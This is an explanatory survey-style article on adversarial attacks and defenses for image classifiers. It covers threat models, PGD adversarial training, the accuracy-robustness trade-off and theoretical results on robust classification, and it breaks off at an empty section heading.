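# Can New Adversarial Defenses Improve Both Robustness and Generalization, and What New Attacks Must Test Them?

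## What do robustness and generalization mean, and what would it take to improve both?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the model err. In the standard case, someone alters a photograph's pixels too slightly to notice, and an image classifier that had labeled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early examples of such inputs to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to work on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to make such inputs for neural networks, and one of the groups coined the term "adversarial example".

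A defense is any change to a model, its training or its inputs that aims to prevent such errors. Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers under attack, and generalization is its performance on inputs it did not see in training. Defenses have usually reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues call this trade-off "inherent". Whether a defense can avoid it depends partly on the kind of generalization meant and the model the defense is compared with.

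### Adversarial examples and threat models

A classifier f takes an input x, here the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is small when the classifier gives the correct label y a high probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 when the correct label gets 90% and about 2.3 when it gets 10%. An attacker can leave θ unchanged and alter x to raise the loss.

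Tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score. An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and labels the image "dog" if the sum is above zero. An attacker may change each color value by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. Changing one value by that much shifts the score by only 0.0003. But an attacker who knows the sign of every weight can change every value in the harmful direction, shifting the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. This would lower a "dog" score of 0.5 to −0.46, so the classifier would no longer label the image "dog". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the score by about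 0.017.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the argument a general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can move the score by ε·m·n. The possible movement grows with n even though the change to each input stays the same size. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range in whichever direction most hurt the classifier. That is a large change, but people could still read the digits.

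They also proposed that deep networks fail for the same reason, because their parts behave almost linearly, but this claim is weaker. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave markedly less linearly along the line from an image to its attacked version than in random directions. The linear sum therefore explains how small changes can add up, but does not fully explain what happens inside a deep network.

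Whether an altered image counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Capability usually means a perturbation budget, which requires the altered input x′ to lie within a distance ε of the original x. Under the ℓ∞ distance, ε limits the change to each color value separately; under the ℓ2 distance, it limits the length of the whole change as one vector. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, while a black-box attacker can at most send it queries. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the attacker's computing effort to these three.

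Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the security principle that a system should stay safe even if its design leaks. They concede that real attackers need not respect an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit, but defend using such limits because they make robustness measurable and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. A model that withstands attacks within these limits may still fail under realistic conditions. Results from different threat models also cannot be compared directly, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, notes for attack success rates.

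### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Take N test images x₁, …, x_N with correct labels y₁, …, y_N, and let 1{…} equal 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Then

standard accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ }

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted change δ. Because δ = 0 is permitted, robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy.

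The word "every" makes the second quantity hard to measure. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public ranking of robust image classifiers. In practice, testers run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. That count is an upper bound, since a better attack might make the model misclassify more of them. Certified defenses give a proven lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

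The definition also assumes that a change within the budget leaves the true label intact, which is sometimes false. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 test images that fooled its best model at ε = 8/255. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label these images, and the team used the results to judge 727 invalid because they now showed something else or nothing recognizable. Three labelers from the team itself are a small sample, but the result suggests that a robust accuracy of 100% is the wrong target at this budget.

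### Adversarial training

The most studied defense trains the classifier on attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E( max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here S is the set of permitted changes and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change with the highest loss for the current parameters. The trainer then chooses parameters that keep this worst loss low, which is the outer minimum.

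For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, or PGD, which improves an attacked image xₜ by repeating one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the direction in which the loss rises for each color value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each value by the step size α in that direction.
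4. Apply the projection Π: pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and keep it within the legal range of pixel values.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

If a color value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, the value may range from 92 to 108. With a step size of 2, if the random start is 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of the full size ε.

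Adversarial training runs this attack on each batch of training images, then updates θ to lower the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels. Each update changes the network, so the next batch needs new attacks. Training with random noise instead protects the network much less. When Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack networks trained on handwritten digits, the error rate was 89.4% after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random noise of the same size, and 17.9% after training on FGSM examples.

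PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, the runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They could not rule out rare points with much higher loss. Using PGD in training also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step that includes a ten-step attack requires nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

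On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Their network reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. At the same budget, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The attacker's knowledge mattered even more. When Mądry and colleagues computed the seven-step attack on a separate, ordinarily trained copy, the defended network still classified 86.0% of the resulting images correctly. If they had tried only that attack, the defense would have looked nearly perfect. The lowest figure, 45.8%, is the closest to the robust accuracy, but it is still only an upper bound.

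### Four senses of generalization

In ordinary machine learning, generalization means how well a model performs on new, unaltered data from the same source as its training data. Standard accuracy on a test set measures it.

A model can also generalize well or badly from attacked training images to attacked test images, which is a separate and harder demand. Adversarial examples can be so rare among natural images that a classifier scores almost perfectly on ordinary test data even though nearly every image has one close to it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the training set almost completely, attacks included. Its accuracy was about 87% on unaltered test images but 47% on attacked ones, roughly 50 points lower than on attacked training images.

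Longer training can widen this gap. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found on four image datasets that overfitting greatly reduced accuracy on attacked test data, though ordinary networks tolerate long training well. No remedy they tried on its own did much better than stopping early. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy rises on training images while falling on test images. The effect is milder at a budget of 2/255 than at larger ones.

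Shifted data are inputs that differ from the training data for reasons other than an attack, such as photographs with blur or sensor noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a standard test of this kind, ImageNet-C, from the large photograph collection ImageNet. Such tests average results over many kinds and strengths of corruption, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst permitted change, so a network can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a defense attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial robustness to common perturbations, which is an improvement in generalization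 to shifted data.

The remaining sense concerns kinds of attack absent from training. Sometimes only the search method is new. At large budgets, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD, although both attacks choose from the same set of permitted images. The networks' robust accuracy had always been low, but FGSM was too weak to reveal it. In other cases the permitted set is new, because the attacker uses a larger budget, a different distance measure, or rotation instead of pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack that succeeds outside the stated threat model does not refute a defense, since the defense was never claimed to work there, though the attack's success is relevant to how useful the defense is in practice.

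### What counts as improving both

A statement that a defense "improves both" needs a baseline, and the literature uses two. The weaker test compares the new defense with earlier robust models. The stronger one compares it with an undefended model. In this invented example, all three models have the same architecture and training data:

| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 |
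|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95% | 0% |
| Earlier defense | 85% | 50% |
| New defense | 88% | 54% |

The new defense has higher standard and robust accuracy than the earlier one, so it passes the weaker test. It fails the stronger test because its standard accuracy is seven points lower than the undefended model's. Almost any defense would beat the undefended model's robust accuracy of zero, so the stronger test depends on standard accuracy.

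Published comparisons mostly use the weaker baseline. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that papers on robust models seldom report the accuracy of an undefended model, and it supplies that comparison for 186 defended models from the RobustBench ranking, in four combinations of dataset and budget. On average, the defended models trailed the best undefended model by 7.7 to 29.5 points of standard accuracy. Some of that gap reflects older or smaller architectures. Against undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture, the average deficit was 3.5 to 17.5 points, and no defended model led by more than 0.40 points. A lead that small is weak evidence of an improvement, because Bunzel took the undefended figures from published sources rather than retraining those models under matching conditions.

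Comparing a defended model with an undefended model of the same architecture better shows how much the defense reduces clean accuracy. Someone choosing a model to deploy will care more about how it compares with the best undefended model of any architecture.

Either comparison also needs the same perturbation budget, data and amount of computing. A smaller perturbation budget makes robust accuracy easier to achieve. Croce and colleagues mark models that used extra training data because such data clearly help both standard and robust accuracy, so a gain may come from the data rather than the defense. Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point, to 71.59%, with the same amount of computing as the previous record holder, and reached 73.71% with more. Only the one-point gain can be attributed to using computing better. The model that reached 73.71% had a standard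 accuracy of 93.68%, nearly six points below the 99.5% that Bunzel lists for the best undefended model.

Even the weaker test is reliable only if the attack used to measure robust accuracy is strong. The invented 54% might come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four automated attacks. If an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defense, cut that figure to 30% while the earlier defense stayed at 50%, the new defense would fail both tests.

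## Why does making a classifier robust usually lower its accuracy?

Adversarial training cost the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues about eight points of standard accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured the cost at several perturbation budgets, with accuracy under attack both before and after adversarial training:

| Budget | Standard accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
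|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% → 89.6% | 1.0% → 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% → 86.5% | 0.1% → 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% → 79.6% | 0.0% → 41.9% |

The loss of standard accuracy grew from 2.6 points at the smallest budget to 12.6 at the largest. The lack of ordinary images in training does not fully explain this loss. When half of each batch was unaltered images, standard accuracy at 8/255 rose by 5.2 points, but robust accuracy fell by 4.4.

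Network size probably matters too. Mądry and colleagues used a network with most layers ten times as wide, and it lost only 7.9 points of accuracy at the same budget. They also found that very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks learned well from ordinary images.

Making a classifier robust seems to lower its accuracy more on harder tasks. For some models defended at 8/255, Bunzel found the undefended accuracy of exactly the same architecture. The defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes.

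### A task on which no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues devised an artificial task for which they could prove that accuracy and robustness conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature s and d weak features w₁, …, w_d:

s = y with probability p, and s = −y otherwise

wᵢ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it misses its mean by more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction. A classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

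An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, the mean it would have for the opposite label, and the averaging classifier is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. Reversing the strong feature would take a shift of more than 1, so a classifier that relies on it alone stays 95% accurate under attack.

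A cleverer classifier might combine the two sources of information, but Tsipras and colleagues proved that this cannot help much. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). The proof compares attacked inputs with the unaltered inputs they come to resemble:

1. Call an input consistent if its strong feature matches the label, which has probability p, and conflicting if it does not. Let a be the classifier's error rate on unaltered consistent inputs and b its error rate on unaltered conflicting ones. Its standard error is pa + (1 − p)b, which by assumption is at most δ.
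2. The attacker reverses the weak features. A consistent input with label +1 then looks exactly like an unaltered conflicting input with label −1. The classifier answers +1 only as often as it would misclassify that conflicting input, so its accuracy on attacked consistent inputs is b. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on attacked conflicting inputs is a.
3. Robust accuracy is therefore at most pb + (1 − p)a.
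4. Since p is at least ½, (1 − p)a is no larger than p²a/(1 − p). Substituting this gives a bound of p/(1 − p) · [pa + (1 − p)b], which is at most δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound on robust accuracy is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19%. The bound rises to 76% for a classifier with 96% standard accuracy and to 95% for one with 95%. To raise its standard accuracy from 95% to 99%, a classifier has to be right on at least four-fifths of the inputs where the weak features contradict the strong one. It must therefore usually follow the weak features on those inputs, which an attacker can exploit.

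The theorem applies to every classifier, including deep networks and the best classifier that unlimited data could produce, provided ε is at least 2η. A narrower theorem in the same paper describes what training produces, but only for soft-margin support vector machines, which are linear classifiers. When η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives such a classifier more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it standard and robust accuracy of p.

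Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their task assumes no classifier is both robust and very accurate. Their proof therefore shows that data can force a trade-off, but not that photographs do. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) derives a related conflict in another simple model, for hard examples whose signal is weaker than the attacker's budget. Adding more of these examples to the training set raises standard accuracy on hard test data but lowers robust accuracy on the same data.

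### Fragile features in real images

Photographs would resemble the artificial task if they contained fragile features, which are patterns that help predict the label but can be reversed by a small change. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers achieve high accuracy by relying on such features. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this view as one of the main explanations for the trade-off, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the argument to medical data.

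Tsipras and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s. After ordinary training, the classifier gave some weight even to pixels that correlated only weakly with the label. After adversarial training, it ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. Since only the available features changed, this is good evidence that fragile features cause the trade-off here, but the result may not carry over to deep networks trained on photographs.

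People recognize objects accurately and are not fooled by tiny pixel changes, which suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, a current network may get part of its accuracy from fragile features and lose that part when adversarial training makes them unusable. Some fragile features are worthless, however, because a pixel in a small training set can seem to predict the label by chance.

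### Errors near the decision boundary

Robust error can be split into two parts. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write it as

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted perturbation can push across a nearby decision boundary, where its answer changes. In the 8/255 row of the table above, the ordinary network had a natural error of 7.8% and a boundary error of 92.2%. Adversarial training cut the boundary error to 37.6% but raised the natural error to 20.4%.

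The equation holds for any classifier and does not by itself imply a conflict, since both parts could be zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which they cannot both be zero. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε, alternately negative and positive. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can push any point into a neighboring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attacker, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

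This example is less troubling than it looks, because the attacker's budget is too large for the data and lets the attacker move each point to a place where the true label is different. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the classes in real image datasets are separated, and used this to prove that a robust and accurate classifier should exist for them.

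Zhang and colleagues also turned the split into a training method, TRADES, which minimizes

E[ L(q(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(q(x), q(x′)) ]

Here q(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the input x, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalizes the network when its probabilities for an attacked image x′ differ from those for the original, even if the original answer was wrong. This penalty pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts.

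On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, raising that weight had these effects:

| Weight 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The trade-off steadily worsened. Going from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowered standard accuracy by 4.3, whereas going from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 6.0 points and lowered standard accuracy by 5.3. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task. The CIFAR-10 figures come from one training method on one network, so they do not set a limit for other methods.

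### Too little data

The conflict in the artificial task would persist with unlimited training data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) instead attributes the trade-off to the limited number of training examples. Adding more examples, even correctly labeled ones, can make predictions on ordinary inputs worse.

A small invented regression shows how this can happen. Suppose the true output is always x₁, and a model learns one weight for x₁ and one for x₂. The correct weights are 1 and 0. The original training data do not constrain either weight, so a method that chooses the smallest weights that fit the data sets both to 0. Now add one altered example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, with its correct output of 1. The smallest weights that fit are now ½ and ½, which improves the weight on x₁ but makes the weight on x₂ wrong. If ordinary inputs vary independently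 around zero, with a variance of 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, the mean squared error rises from 1 to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 2.75. With enough varied examples, the model would learn both weights exactly and this error would disappear.

The proposed remedy is robust self-training. An ordinarily trained model labels extra unlabeled inputs, and the robust model trains on these as well. This keeps the robust model's predictions on ordinary inputs close to the ordinary model's. In the invented regression, the weights that fit the altered example and stay closest to the original model on ordinary inputs are 10/11 and 1/11. The error then falls to about 0.09, lower than before the altered example was added. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* proves that self-training eliminates the trade-off in linear regression without noise. For deep networks, its evidence comes from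 experiments on CIFAR-10.

However, more data does not steadily shrink the loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that the standard accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell below that of ordinary networks only as the training set grew. The 2020 paper on self-training describes earlier simulations in which, for small perturbations, the gap in standard error first widened with more data and then closed. The two findings are compatible if image datasets are still small enough that more data widens the gap, but nobody has shown this.

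### Robust overfitting

Training for longer on the same data can also reduce robustness. Rice and colleagues adversarially trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. Its robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after pass 100, when they first reduced the size of the training steps, and fell to 48.6% by the end.

Between its peak and the end of training, robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points, while standard accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6%. Robust overfitting therefore worsens the tradeoff, but it does not explain why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, further training of existing robust models lowered both standard and robust accuracy.

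Stopping training at the right moment avoids most of this waste. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images to decide when to stop, and a smaller network came within 0.2 points of its best robust accuracy. Larger networks reached higher peaks in robust accuracy but still declined with further training. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES on the same architecture and attack. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage had come from choosing a good moment to stop.

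In theory, the decline is avoidable. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that sufficiently large networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on attacked test data, if the classes are well separated and the perturbations suitably limited. Their proof constructs such networks but does not guarantee that training will find them. The researchers also conclude that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable.

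### Raising accuracy with constant pixels

Most experiments add robustness and measure the accuracy lost, but Bai and colleagues tried the reverse. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of pixels with a fixed value, which carry no information about the label, and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. Standard accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%. Some of that gain may come from the larger image rather than the constant values, because the network's first layer moves in steps of two pixels and suits large inputs. The 90.47% baseline was also low compared with the 93.02% Bunzel lists for an ordinary network of the same type.

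Bai and colleagues report that robustness fell as accuracy rose, but their undefended network had almost no robustness to begin with. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 0.07% to 0.00% after the change. A fair test of the trade-off would have to start with an adversarially trained network.

They then attacked the enlarged images, reset the inserted pixels to their fixed value, and classified the result. Accuracy under PGD rose to 88.11%. They take this as evidence that the network's loss rises most steeply along the inserted pixels, so the attack acts mainly on them. This is plausible, but 88.11% is not a robust accuracy because the attack did not account for the reset. An attacker who knew about the reset would change only the original pixels. Accuracy also depended heavily on the spacing of the inserted pixels. It was 88.11% when the image was enlarged fivefold in each direction, 12.67% at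 fourfold and 0.01% at twofold.

### Which causes lie in the data and which in the training

A cause lies in the data if it would affect even the best possible classifier, with unlimited examples and computing. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues and the alternating strips of Zhang and colleagues meet that condition by design. Fragile features in photographs meet it only to the extent that no robust feature carries the same information, and the experiment with handwritten digits cannot show whether that is true of photographs. The size of the budget also matters, since a larger budget makes more features fragile.

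The remaining causes depend on how people train the model and how much data they have. More examples can remove the harm from augmentation, a wider network can learn where a small one fails, and stopping early prevents most robust overfitting. The weakness along the constant pixels also comes from training, because those pixels contain no information about the label and no classifier needs to be sensitive to them.

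Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *Robust Alignment* that the training method is part of the cause. They selected the CIFAR-10 training images that a network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attacks on these images during adversarial training barely changed robust accuracy and, at a suitable strength, improved standard accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

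Researchers disagree about why images near the boundary cause trouble. The common view is that networks do not learn the hardest attacked images well enough, but Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned but Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that networks learn them too much, because training forces the network to treat an image and its attacked version as the same and so puts the decision boundary in the wrong place. Wang and Liu also worked on *Robust Alignment*, so the two papers do not independently support this explanation. However, the experiment with weaker attacks does not depend on the explanation, and its results indicate that part of the accuracy lost in standard adversarial training brings no gain in robustness.

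## Does theory allow a classifier that is both robust and accurate?

Better training can recover lost accuracy only if a classifier that is both robust and more accurate exists, which depends only on the data. Even if one exists, a limited training set may not contain enough information to identify it, or finding it may take too much computation. Results on these three questions can seem contradictory, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the data.

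### Separated classes

A robust and accurate classifier exists if images of different classes are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues measured this in ℓ∞ distance, with color values scaled from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
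| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of 255 levels in some color value, while an attacker may usually change each value by at most 8. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images.

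If the classes are at least 2r apart, a robust classifier exists. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. A photograph of a dog is at distance 0 from the dogs and at least 2r from every other class. An attacker who moves it by less than r leaves it less than r from the dogs and more than r from every other class, so the label stays "dog". If the gap in the CIFAR-10 training set held for all possible images, this classifier would withstand changes of almost 27 levels.

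However, nobody can build this classifier, because it requires every possible image of every class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbor rule, which may be inaccurate because a test image that is far from the training images of other classes can be even farther from those of its own. Yang and colleagues concede that a finite sample cannot rule out closer pairs of unseen images from different classes, though they argue such pairs must be rare. Given their evidence, robust and accurate classifiers probably exist for these curated datasets. The argument does not apply to the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, because its classes overlap.

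### Simple models as the obstacle

A robust classifier may exist but be more complex than the models in use. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives an example in which each feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. The sum of 100,000 such features averages 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost always right. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000, enough to reverse its sign.

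Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier can have a robust error close to zero on this task, however many features there are. Among linear classifiers that either count a feature fully or ignore it, those that count more features have a lower standard error but a higher robust error. The trade-off disappears if the classifier first rounds every feature to +1 or −1, because rounding undoes the attack and the classifier loses no accuracy to it.

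Another of Nakkiran's examples has no such simple repair. The label is a function g of a string of bits, and no algorithm can compute g noticeably better than guessing without taking exponential time. The input contains the bits and one extra number that reveals the label but is small enough for an attacker to erase. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the extra number, while a robust one has to compute g from the bits.

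Nakkiran acknowledges that functions this hard are unlikely to occur in nature. The examples prove that a trade-off can come from the model rather than the data, but not that this happens with photographs. Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks lost less accuracy, which fits the idea, although these networks may simply be easier to train.

### How far a robust boundary has to move

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, place no limits on the model, so a two-class classifier can be any region of the input space. They compare the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more probable label and so has the highest possible standard accuracy, with the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack at budget ε.

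Their measure of accuracy is geometric. It is the Hausdorff distance between the two classifiers' positive regions, meaning the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, they proved that

distance ≤ C₀ · √ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary may have corners

distance ≤ C₁ · ε if the boundary is smooth

If the budget ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, so corners can make the bound much looser. The constants C₀ and C₁ depend on the data but not on ε. Examples in the paper indicate that neither rate can be improved in general.

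The theorem assumes that the probability densities of the two classes are continuous and never both zero, and that the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. This rules out wide regions where the classes are almost equally likely and a small budget could move the boundary a long way. Because the densities are nearly equal close to the boundary, a small shift there should reduce standard accuracy only slightly.

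The result has three limitations. It gives no figure for robust accuracy, and the classifier with the fewest errors under attack may still make many. It also cannot be combined with the argument from separated classes, because that argument needs empty gaps between the classes and Morris and colleagues require some data everywhere. Finally, C₁ typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, d · ε = 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96. Two images can be at most 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so the bound places no limit on the boundary unless the rest of the constant is below about 0.01.

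### The number of examples

Morris and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem for finite data. It requires roughly ε^(−1.5d) examples if the boundary has corners, and slightly more than ε^(−2d) for the tighter guarantee with a smooth boundary. With a budget of ε = 0.1 and only d = 10 dimensions, these are about 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ examples. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smaller requirement is about 10^6,900 images. These numbers are sufficient for the proof, but fewer examples might be enough. Morris and colleagues would hope to need only enough examples to put one in every ball of radius ε, but even that number grows exponentially with dimension.

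Schmidt and colleagues found a much smaller requirement for data with a simple structure. In their model, each of d features equals +1 or −1 times the label, on average, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to about d^¼. A linear classifier that uses a single example as its weights already has a standard error of at most 1%. For robustness, it needs about ε²√d examples:

1. A new input's score is about d in the right direction.
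2. An attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. With one example, the weights are mostly noise of size d^¼, so the shift is about ε · d · d^¼.
3. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The shift falls below d once n exceeds about ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better on this task. For 3,072 features, √d is about 55. In a related data model with features of +1 and −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature needs only one example. How much extra data robustness requires therefore depends on both the data and the classifier.

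Robust learning can need more examples than standard learning even when the classes are separated. If a straight line can divide two classes, any such line has perfect standard accuracy, but the most robust one lies midway between them. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) explains that the harder task of finding this midway line requires examples near the edges of the classes, because only those examples fix its position.

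Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, argue that lack of data is probably not the main obstacle. If a finite set of candidates is known to include a robust classifier, an algorithm can test them all on the same examples, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Even 2^d candidates require a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Morris and colleagues get an exponential requirement because they allow almost any shape of boundary. Photographs have far more structure than such boundaries require, but nobody knows how much.

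Experiments suggest that learning from finite data is at least part of the problem. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, to the TRADES method. On SVHN, standard accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. An undefended network with dropout still had higher standard accuracy, at 96.7%.

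### The number of parameters

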